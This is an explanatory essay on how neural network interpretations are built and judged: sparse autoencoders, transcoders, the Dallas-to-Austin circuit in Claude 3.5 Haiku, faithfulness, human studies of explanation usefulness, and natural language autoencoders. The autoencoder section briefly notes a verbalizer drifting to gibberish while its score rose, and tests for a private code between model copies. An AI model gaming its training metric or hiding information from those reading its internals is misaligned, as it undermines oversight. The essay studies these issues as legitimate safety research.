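# What makes an interpretation of a neural network understandable to humans, and how accurate it must be for safety

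## What it means to interpret a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers into another through a series of layers. The networks behind chatbots take in text as a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and repeatedly output a guess at the next token until the guesses form an answer. Developers choose the network's layout and a training procedure, but they don't write the rules for those guesses. The training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the guesses. Developers can look up every weight and still be unable to say why the network gave a particular answer.

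Interpretability research tries to explain what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Its mechanistic branch looks for the explanation in the network's internal computation. Safety is a major motive for the research, because behavioural tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try and may not reveal that a network is behaving well for a bad reason. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models do and what people understand of how they do it may widen as models grow.

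*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) says that people understand a network's decisions when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it. The paper divides interpretation into breaking the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. A description may be a label, a sentence, a short program or a circuit (a diagram of connected parts). It has to be simpler than the network for people to read it, so it always leaves something out, and the hard part is telling whether the omissions matter.

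### From activations to features

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, process each position separately using thousands of neurons, units that each compute one number.

The obvious way to interpret an MLP is to take one neuron at a time, collect the texts that strongly activate it, and look for what they have in common. Often a neuron's texts have nothing in common, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. They usually explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over several of them.

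For example, suppose a layer's activation is two numbers, and the network must represent three concepts: Texas, rhyme and French. It can give each concept an arrow in the plane, 120 degrees apart, with Texas at (1, 0), rhyme at (−0.5, 0.87) and French at (−0.5, −0.87). The first number now changes with all three concepts, so it is hard to interpret on its own, but the concepts can still be read using the arrows. If only Texas is present, the activation is (1, 0). Multiplying it entry by entry with each arrow and adding the results gives a score of 1 for Texas and −0.5 for the other two, and setting negative scores to zero leaves only Texas. If Texas and rhyme are both present, each scores only 0.5. The method works best when few concepts are present at once, because the scores become less clear as more are added.

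A feature is a direction, like one of these arrows, that researchers take to represent one property of the input. Nobody observes features directly. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares them to subatomic particles, which physicists posit to explain what they can observe.

To find feature directions in a real network, researchers train a second network on the activations of the first, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Given an activation x, the SAE computes a long list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. It then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Df + c, where each column of D is one feature's direction. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty for having many features active at once. This objective doesn't measure whether people can understand the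 features. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that unreadable directions would satisfy it equally well, and that somebody has to establish readability afterwards, usually by looking at the inputs where a feature is most active and naming what they share.

An SAE shows what an activation contains but not what the next layer does with it. To study that, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders, which are sparse like SAEs but are trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. On models of up to 1.4 billion weights, they found that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and readability. Replacing all of a model's MLPs with transcoders produces a replacement model, a more readable network that researchers can study instead of the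 original. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes this kind of substitution as the dominant remedy for networks that are hard to read directly.

Recent results have weakened the case against reading neurons directly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that many of their features align strongly with a single neuron of the original MLP, both in the input direction they respond to and in the output direction they write. In late layers, these features made up around half of all feature activity. They also reappeared more consistently than the other features when a transcoder was retrained from a different random start. Neurons were about as readable as transcoder features when judged only by their strongest activations. Over their full range of activations, neurons still respond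 to a mixture of things, so how polysemantic a neuron is depends a good deal on how strongly it is firing.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied these tools to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it output "Austin". A person would reason in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have learned to pair Dallas directly with Austin.

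The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a variant in which each feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later one. It had 30 million features. They used it to draw an attribution graph for the sentence, in which the nodes are the active features and the links show how strongly each feature raised or lowered another's activation. They then pruned the graph and grouped related features by hand. In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and the "Texas" and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features.

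So far this describes the replacement model. To test it on the original model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it output things that were not capitals. The researchers then repeated the analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified a group of "California" features. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" in the Dallas sentence, the model output "Sacramento".

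The experiment is persuasive because the original model produced that answer. As Šekrst and Geld point out, if a replacement model misdescribed the original, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear. The swap is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku has an internal representation of the US state in question and can use it to find a capital. A stored pairing of Dallas with Austin would not easily explain the answer Sacramento.

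The swap is weaker evidence about the "Texas" feature itself, because that feature belongs to the transcoder. The researchers changed the original model's activations along directions that the transcoder supplied. Those directions may represent more than the label "Texas" describes (one of the Texas features was active on text about the state's law and government), and the original model may not divide its computation in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues also found direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the path through Texas. The swap therefore shows that the two-step path can determine the answer when researchers intervene on it, but not how much that path contributes when the model answers "Austin" without intervention.

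The method also has limits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on methods, reports that the researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several layers and kept the one with the largest effect, which makes the test coarse. The graph also takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why information about Dallas moved to the end of the sentence. Dallas was also one of the successful cases. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

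In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the same kind of question through Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder. They found 257 neurons with a large influence on the answer and picked out 23 by hand, which fell into six groups that match the earlier categories, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model output the capitals of other states. Steering worked as expected for every group except "state", where it didn't change the top answer. Because Llama is a different model, these results don't prove that the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku is right, but they make it much less likely that the Texas step is an artifact of the transcoder.

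### Two kinds of faithfulness

The worry about the transcoder illustrates a general distinction that Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. A description is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the network's internal steps.

Two programs, Lookup and TwoStep, could each take any of a thousand American cities, such as Dallas, and name the capital of its state. Lookup has a single table that pairs every city with that capital. TwoStep has one table from cities to states and another from states to capitals. The programs agree on all thousand cities, so Lookup describes TwoStep's behaviour perfectly. But it is a wrong account of how TwoStep works, because Lookup never computes "Texas". The error is harmless until someone changes TwoStep. If Texas moved its capital to Houston and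 a programmer updated the one entry for Texas in TwoStep's second table, the answer would change for every Texan city. A person who thought of TwoStep as Lookup would expect one changed entry to affect only one city.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness in terms of activations. Suppose a network's activations at layer i are xᵢ, and an explanation implies that they should be sᵢ. The explanation is explanatorily faithful, over some distribution of input data, to the extent that sᵢ closely matches xᵢ at every layer. Behavioural faithfulness depends only on the final output. Both come in degrees, and an explanation that is faithful on one set of data may not be on another.

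A replacement model can be made to match the original's behaviour on a single prompt by construction. Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms to the replacement model so that its activations and outputs on that prompt equal the original's exactly. This match is therefore no evidence that the mechanisms agree. Without the corrections, the replacement model built from their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

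An interpretation can match a network's output at every layer and still compute that output differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, studies a one-layer network that computes the absolute value of each number it receives, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on ordinary random inputs recovered those two pieces almost exactly. Olah then made one input, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, recur in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed an extra feature that recognised this input and produced the whole output for it. The sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three, so training favoured this shortcut, even though the original network has no such feature. Read literally, the layer-by-layer definition would accept this transcoder, because the layer's output is right. The definition's strictness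 depends on how finely it divides the computation into steps.

Cross-layer transcoders can go wrong in more ways because their features can skip layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a toy network that computes a logical formula in two steps, and reports that the transcoder learned to produce the same results in one. In the Dallas example, a tool biased towards short paths is more likely to omit a real Texas step than to add a false one, so the graph's direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" deserves more suspicion than the path through Texas.

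### A chain of approximations

A description of a network is one link in a chain of representations. The training data represent the world, and the network represents the data in that training fits it to their regularities. The description then represents the network, and the reader's understanding represents the description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the first two links when they write that training data inherit structure from the natural world and that a network can learn or approximate this structure.

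Any link can fail while the others hold. If Texas moved its capital, old text would still name Austin. Even if a network learned that text perfectly, a description captured the network perfectly, and a reader understood the description perfectly, the reader would be wrong about Texas. Similarly, if a feature that mostly tracks Texan law is labeled "Texas", a reader who sees the label misses information that the data, the network and the transcoder all preserved.

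The errors at each link cannot be added up, because they have no common unit. If they were distances, their sum would be an upper limit on the distance from one end of the chain to the other. But the gap between data and world concerns which situations the data cover and how often, the gap between description and network concerns activations or outputs, and the gap between description and reader concerns what a person can correctly predict. A small error at one link does not make up for an unmeasured error at another.

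In a research roadmap for PIBBSS, an AI safety organisation, Lauren Greenspan (2025) describes a closely related chain: "Data represents reality, NNs represent data", and interpretation turns what the network has learned into abstractions that people can follow. Greenspan proposes using renormalization, a method physicists use to drop fine detail from a theory while keeping its large-scale behaviour, as a framework for interpretability. Greenspan wants methods that keep interpretations both faithful and readable, but leaves open whether there is a "right way" to build them. The answer depends, among other things, on how well the data approximate reality (or the piece of it under study), how one defines human interpretability, and how good the approximations and interpretations need to be for safety.

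The roadmap raises those three questions without answering them. The Dallas example makes them look easier than they are, because everyone knows what a state is, anyone can check that Austin is the capital of Texas, and a wrong answer would have few consequences. Safety researchers would like to find concepts such as deception in a network, but Greenspan thinks it is unclear whether such concepts have any natural counterpart among the network's own representations.

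## Defining and testing human understanding of an explanation

Researchers debated how to define interpretability well before anyone trained an SAE on a language model, and most definitions still in use come from work on much simpler models. These definitions describe several different properties, and a model can have one without the others. Three examples show the differences. The first is a decision tree that a bank uses to approve loans, with at most three yes-or-no questions: whether the applicant earns over $50,000, has missed a payment in the past year, and has held the same job for two years. The second is a spam filter with a weight for each of 10,000 words. It adds up the weights of the words in an email and flags the email if the total is above zero. The third is an SAE feature that researchers have labeled "Texas".

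### What counts as interpretable

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about the result, for instance that training always reaches the same solution.

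The loan tree is simulatable, because anyone can answer three questions in their head. The spam filter is harder to judge. Reading all 10,000 weights at five seconds each would take about 14 hours, but an email with 100 different words uses only 100 of the weights, and adding them up takes less than ten minutes. Lipton noticed the same difference in decision trees, where the total number of branches can grow much faster than the path that any one input follows. He suggested that simulatability may come in two types, one based on the size of the model and one based on the work per prediction. For both types, what counts as a reasonable time is subjective. The SAE feature isn't simulatable in either sense, because its strength depends on hundreds or thousands of activations that a person could only get by running the language model by hand.

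The spam filter does better on decomposability because each of its weights has a plain meaning, such as "the word 'prize' raises the score by 0.8". Lipton warns that such readings can be fragile. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The SAE's computation of a feature is not decomposable, because its inputs are activations with no individual meaning. But researchers train SAEs to make the rest of the network decomposable, with features as its readable parts.

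Lipton notes that training a linear model like the spam filter provably converges to a unique solution. For trees, any such guarantee depends on the training method. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) includes one method, GOSDT, that produces provably minimal trees. SAEs have no such guarantee, and retraining one from a different random start can give different features.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three properties as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions. Suppose the bank replaced the questions in its loan tree with coded ones, such as whether "v17" was greater than 3. A clerk with the applicant's file could still compute every decision, but could not explain any part of the tree or say how the bank had built it. Simulatability is also a strange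 thing to call understanding, because a person can follow a procedure by rote and have no idea why it gives the answers it does.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, called a system interpretable to the extent that someone can explain it to people in terms they understand. This gives no verdict on the tree, the filter or the feature until someone finds out which terms people understand, and Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to find out by testing. They described three levels of evaluation:

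- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task. Loan officers might use the tree to look for applicants whom the bank wrongly refused.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task, often with lay people. They might guess the spam filter's verdicts from a list of its 20 largest weights.
- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and relies on a measurable proxy, such as the number of SAE features active at once.

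They say a proxy is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* caps the depth of trees to keep them simulatable, which is a fairly safe proxy. Sparsity in an SAE is less safe, since unreadable features can be just as sparse as readable ones. A language model that grades explanations in place of a human reader is also a proxy.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argued in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks are already explainable. A full list of a network's weights, together with the input and the rule that the network outputs the most probable class, logically implies the output. That satisfies a classic philosophical account of explanation. A longer explanation is still an explanation, though it is harder to understand, and how much harder depends on the reader. Erasmus and colleagues therefore define interpretation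 as the process by which people turn an explanation into a more understandable one.

By this definition, the 10,000 weights already explain why the filter flagged an email. Listing only the weights of the words in that email is a local interpretation, which covers a single case but is still exact. Keeping only the 20 largest weights is an approximate interpretation, which will sometimes give the wrong verdict. The label "Texas" is also approximate. The SAE's formula explains exactly when the feature is active, but it is hard to read. Erasmus and colleagues also show that an exact local interpretation can mislead. If a network computes the absolute value of a number, "it outputs its input" is a perfect description for positive numbers but wrong for every negative one.

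Some philosophers hold that an explanation has to suit its audience, and they would deny that a list of weights explains anything. But even they can accept that whether a simplification is faithful to the network is a separate question from whether it helps a reader, and that testing whether it helps calls for experiments with readers.

### Understanding as a difference in performance

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) turned two of Lipton's properties, simulatability and decomposability, into survey questions. People picked a formula's output from several options to show simulatability, and answered questions about how the formula behaved as one variable changed to show decomposability. The score was the share of correct answers. Such a score can mislead for a neural network, because people can often guess what a network will do from common sense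 without understanding the network.

Barez and colleagues deal with this by subtracting what people can do unaided. They define explanation utility as

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation),

where the readers predict the model's behaviour on inputs that the explanation did not cover. To take an invented example, suppose readers predict the spam filter's verdict on 200 new emails. Without help they get 124 right, or 62%. With a list of the 20 most heavily weighted words they get 158 right, or 79%. The explanation utility of the list is 0.79 − 0.62 = 0.17. The result depends on how hard the emails were as well as on the list. If the readers had started at 95%, even a perfect explanation could have added only 0.05, so utilities from different tasks are hard to compare.

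Debugging utility has the same form:

P(error fixed | with explanation) − P(error fixed | no explanation).

Suppose engineers repair 20 of the filter's 50 known errors without the word list, and 23 of 50 comparable errors with it. The list's debugging utility is 0.46 − 0.40 = 0.06. An explanation that is good for prediction can easily be poor for repair. Knowing that "prize" sets off the filter helps a reader predict the next false alarm, but an engineer also needs to know how to lower the word's weight without letting real spam through.

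Barez and colleagues also recommend using a statistic such as Cohen's kappa to check whether different readers interpret the same explanation in the same way. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of cases on which two readers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people each read 100 sentences and mark the ones that fit the label "Texas law". Each marks ten sentences, and four of these are the same. They agree on those four and on the 84 that neither marked, so pₒ is 0.88. If each had marked ten sentences at random, they would have agreed on about 82 of the 100, so pₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.06 / 0.18, or about 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, which means the two people have rather different ideas of what the label covers. Even high agreement would not prove that they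 were right, since a misleading label can mislead everyone in the same way.

None of these formulas has a natural passing score. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that any threshold for success may lack a theoretical basis, and that human studies are slow, expensive and subjective.

### Experiments with human readers

People have trouble with far fewer than 10,000 weights. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some participants had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Some could see the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. For the main comparison, the researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the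 same rounded price, so the groups differed only in how the model looked to them.

Participants guessed each of the model's predictions before seeing it. Those who saw two weights guessed best, as the researchers had expected. Those who saw eight weights guessed worst, even worse than those who saw none. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but the result held up in their second experiment. In Barez and colleagues' terms, showing the eight weights had negative explanation utility, although the weights described the model completely and exactly.

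The experiments also tested whether participants could catch a mistake. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it much too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected information overload, and two later experiments supported this explanation. People corrected the model better when they had made their own estimates before seeing the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. The participants were lay people working quickly on a familiar subject, and a trained auditor might do better. Still, catching mistakes is a large part of why safety researchers want explanations, and here a faithful explanation made people worse at it.

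Most neural networks are too large to show people directly, so researchers show them explanations of individual outputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five methods for producing such explanations on undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One network classified excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted a network's outputs, received explanations, and then predicted the same outputs again. Hase and Bansal balanced the test cases so that the network was wrong as often as it was right. Otherwise, students could have scored well by working out the correct answer and assuming the network would give it.

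They used two kinds of test. In forward simulation, students saw a new input and predicted the output. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input with its output and predicted what would happen after an edit to the input. (Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed asking people which edit would change the output, and *Rules or Weights?* (2026) still does it that way. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the version in which the reader predicts the result of an edit.)

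Over 39 tests and 2,166 responses, only two effects were clearly different from zero. LIME, a method that lists the most influential parts of an input with approximate weights, raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 percentage points (95% margin ±8.83). A method that showed students a similar stored example raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 9.53 points (±8.55). Hase and Bansal reported 20 such comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold we would expect one to look significant even if no explanation helped. The two positive results are therefore weak evidence that the methods work, and the wide margins mean that the study could have missed useful effects because it was too small.

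In one of the failures, the explanation was correct but didn't help the students predict the network's output. The network had rated a film review as positive, and a method called Anchor, which looks for words that make an output very likely, gave "bittersweet" as the reason. The students then had to predict the rating of an edited review in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet". The explanation covered only reviews that contained "bittersweet", so it didn't apply to the edited one.

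### Reading single neurons and features

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people could understand the individual units inside an image network, which are roughly its neurons, rather than explanations of its outputs. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks, and about 76,000 responses passed the quality checks. Each worker saw nine reference images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. When the references were natural photographs, workers were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger networks and larger training sets made no practical difference, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, a design from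 almost a decade earlier.

The 80% comes from the easiest possible test, in which the two new images were the most and least activating ones available. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two of the networks with slightly less extreme images, starting from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, and accuracy dropped sharply. People's accuracy on a unit in the easy test was also a poor predictor of how much it would drop in the harder one. People had learned what activated the unit most strongly, but much less about how it responded the rest of the time.

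Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoided this problem by drawing examples from the whole range of a feature's activations. They tested SAE features from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. Readers saw five snippets of text and no label for the feature. Four of the snippets activated the feature, and readers had to find the intruder that did not. Over 56 features, they found it 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When the snippets came from the strongest activations, they found it 78% of the time. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven below 30%. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as interpretable if people can intuitively tell what activates it, even if nobody can put it into a sentence.

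The readers were the authors, who have seen far more SAE features than most people, so the 65% may not apply to other readers. On a smaller set of 40 features, two readers' scores had a correlation of 0.87. This is encouraging, but it means that they found the same features easy or hard, and they could still have interpreted those features differently.

A more recent test, in *SAEExplainer* (2026), did use written explanations. Three annotators each read explanations of 50 features and decided which of two similar texts activated each feature. With the best method for writing explanations, they averaged 43.67 correct out of 50, compared with 25 expected from guessing. This is a good score on a hard comparison, but the test, like the intruder test, measures whether people know when a feature is active. A reader could get every item right without knowing what the language model does with the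 feature, which is what explanation utility is supposed to measure.

Some of the errors in such studies come from the readers rather than the features. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) measured an error rate of roughly 13% among crowd workers who marked whether a concept was present in an image. Removing unreliable readers can create a different bias. In a user study for *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people tried to name what activated two SAE features of a vision model, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water. The researchers excluded people whose answers for both features were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know". Some of those people may not have been trying, but others may have tried and not understood the features, and their answers are valid results in a study of understanding.

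### Feeling that one understands

Hase and Bansal's study gives no reason to replace tests of how well people predict a network's output with people's ratings of its explanations, although ratings are much easier to collect. Students rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the network "thought what it did". An explanation that combined several methods got some of the highest ratings, yet it raised the students' prediction accuracy on the income data by only 0.33 points. For the movie reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the study can't rule out a modest link between ratings and accuracy.

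Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a similar gap between what people said and what they did. In their first experiment, participants who saw the two-weight model reported slightly more confidence in their model's predictions than participants with the hidden eight-input model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not follow those predictions any more closely. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

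Philosophers disagree about what understanding is. Erasmus and colleagues describe one account in which it is the psychological state of grasping a correct explanation, and another, from Henk de Regt, in which a scientist finds a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. De Regt's account suits interpretability better because it describes an ability that an experimenter can test, whereas the feeling of having grasped an explanation is the same whether or not the explanation is correct. His account also doesn't count a clerk who works through a coded loan tree by rote as understanding it.

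### Experts and new concepts

All of these results depend on who is reading the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that people process explanations in "cognitive chunks", and that expertise changes what counts as one chunk. To a clinician, "neurological disorder" may be a single idea covering many diseases. Experts may prefer a larger model that confirms what they know to a smaller, more opaque one. Time matters as well, since a doctor at a bedside has moments to read an explanation and a scientist may have days. Barez and colleagues add that explanations which are clear to interpretability researchers may be opaque to experts in the network's subject matter, and vice versa.

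Readers can also learn, so a description that nobody understands today may become understandable. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines have different concepts, and that people will need new words for some of the machines' concepts. If they are right, labeling every feature with a familiar phrase will hide the concepts that the network has and people lack.

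The best evidence that people can learn such concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without learning from human games. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the program's activations. To find one, they took the activations z⁺ along a line of play that AlphaZero had chosen and z⁻ along a worse line that it had considered. They then looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, for which v·z⁺ was higher than v·z⁻ at each step. Such a vector represents something that AlphaZero's chosen lines have in common.

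Most vectors found this way may not be new or useful to people, so the researchers filtered them. They kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI system, so that it improved faster at the relevant positions after seeing examples, and that carried information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. They had reason to expect such concepts because, in two late layers of the network, activations varied along more independent directions for positions from AlphaZero's games than for positions from grandmasters' games.

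Schut and colleagues then taught the remaining concepts to four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions. The grandmasters tried to solve positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same concept. Afterwards, they were better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. In one example, most players would use a rook to continue attacking the black king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and regroups on the other side of the board, a slow plan that is the only way to keep its advantage. The researchers say such concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them. The grandmasters learned them from examples, much as Paulo and Belrose's readers recognised features without a label.

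Four players and a before-and-after comparison are not enough to estimate precisely how much anyone learned. It is also unclear how much the grandmasters learned about AlphaZero itself. Its moves are usually excellent, so a player who simply got better at this type of position would match them more often without understanding the network any better. Hase and Bansal could guard against this by including many cases in which their network was wrong, but AlphaZero plays better than any human, so there are few such cases to use. The AlphaZero researchers chose grandmasters because the concepts might be just simple enough for them to learn. An average player might have learned nothing from the same positions, so a safety claim that depends on people understanding a description has to specify which people, and how much teaching they need first.

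## Plain-language descriptions scored by machines

A single transcoder can have millions of features, too many for people to describe and score. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to do both. This makes it practical to describe every neuron in a network, but the score measures how well a language model can use a description, and a person may do better or worse.

### Labels for single neurons

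In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 wrote a short label for what each neuron responded to, based on some text and the neuron's activation on each token. To test simulatability with a machine instead of a human reader, a simulator, also a language model, then predicted the neuron's activation on each token from only the label and some text. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

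According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, the vast majority of the labels scored poorly, and GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. Over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had a label that scored at least 0.8.

Even a wrong label can score that high. Suppose a neuron is active on ten tokens out of 100, all of them about Texas. Nine of those ten come from court rulings, as does one token on which the neuron is inactive. The label "court rulings" is wrong, but it correctly predicts whether the neuron is active on 98 of the 100 tokens, and the correlation is 0.89. If the next text contained rulings from Ohio, the label would wrongly predict that the neuron was active on them. OpenAI acknowledged that its labels only described correlations and might do very poorly on unfamiliar text. The labels also left out how a neuron affects the rest of the network. A neuron that is active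 on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the same label would fit both.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 labels more strictly. One test checked whether a neuron was active on all text that referred to the labeled concept and no other text. Another used interventions on the neuron to check whether the concept's influence on the model passed through it. Even the labels to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence had high error rates, and the interventions showed little or no causal effect. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) still describes simulation scoring as a popular way to evaluate labels.

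### Turning an activation into text and back

A newer method does without neurons and features and describes a whole activation at once. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced it at Anthropic in May 2026, and Slava Chalnev independently arrived at much the same idea. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two modified copies of the model under study. Each round of training goes as follows:

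1. The verbalizer receives an activation h in the place where a word would normally enter the model, inside a fixed prompt that asks for a description. It writes four or five short snippets of text.
2. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads the text and outputs its own estimate of the activation, ĥ.
3. The squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² is the error. Ordinary regression adjusts the reconstructor to reduce it. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest errors more likely.

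Nobody has to supply a correct description at any point. That is the method's main attraction, since nobody knows what the correct descriptions are.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the mean activation and E is an average over many activations. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6) reached between 0.6 and 0.8. These figures compare vectors with vectors. An FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the text is true.

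The error term does not require the text to be readable either. In early runs that started from unmodified copies of the model, the verbalizer's text sometimes turned to gibberish while the FVE rose. The researchers prevented this with a warm start and a penalty. For the warm start, they showed Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text, asked it what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each one, and trained both copies on its answers. This alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. The penalty was on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the probability the verbalizer now gives each possible next token and q is the probability it gave after the warm start. The sum is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the verbalizer gives more probability to tokens that were unlikely after the warm start.

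The text is readable because the verbalizer imitates Claude's summaries and is penalized for drifting from them. No human reader takes part in the training, and the summaries are guesses about what a model represents.

### Anthropic's own tests of accuracy

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests around information they expected an activation to contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation reveals it. Scores on all five rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The researchers note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five, so the tests are useful for comparing autoencoders but don't show that an autoencoder is needed.

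They also checked whether the two copies used a private code. If the reconstructor relied on odd word choices or on the order of the snippets, rewording or reordering the text should ruin the reconstruction. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French each lowered the FVE only a little.

The descriptions scored worse on truth. Another Claude model split them into claims about the input text and checked each one. For Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about its themes, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about details. Most of the false claims were still related to the subject of the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the FVE kept rising.

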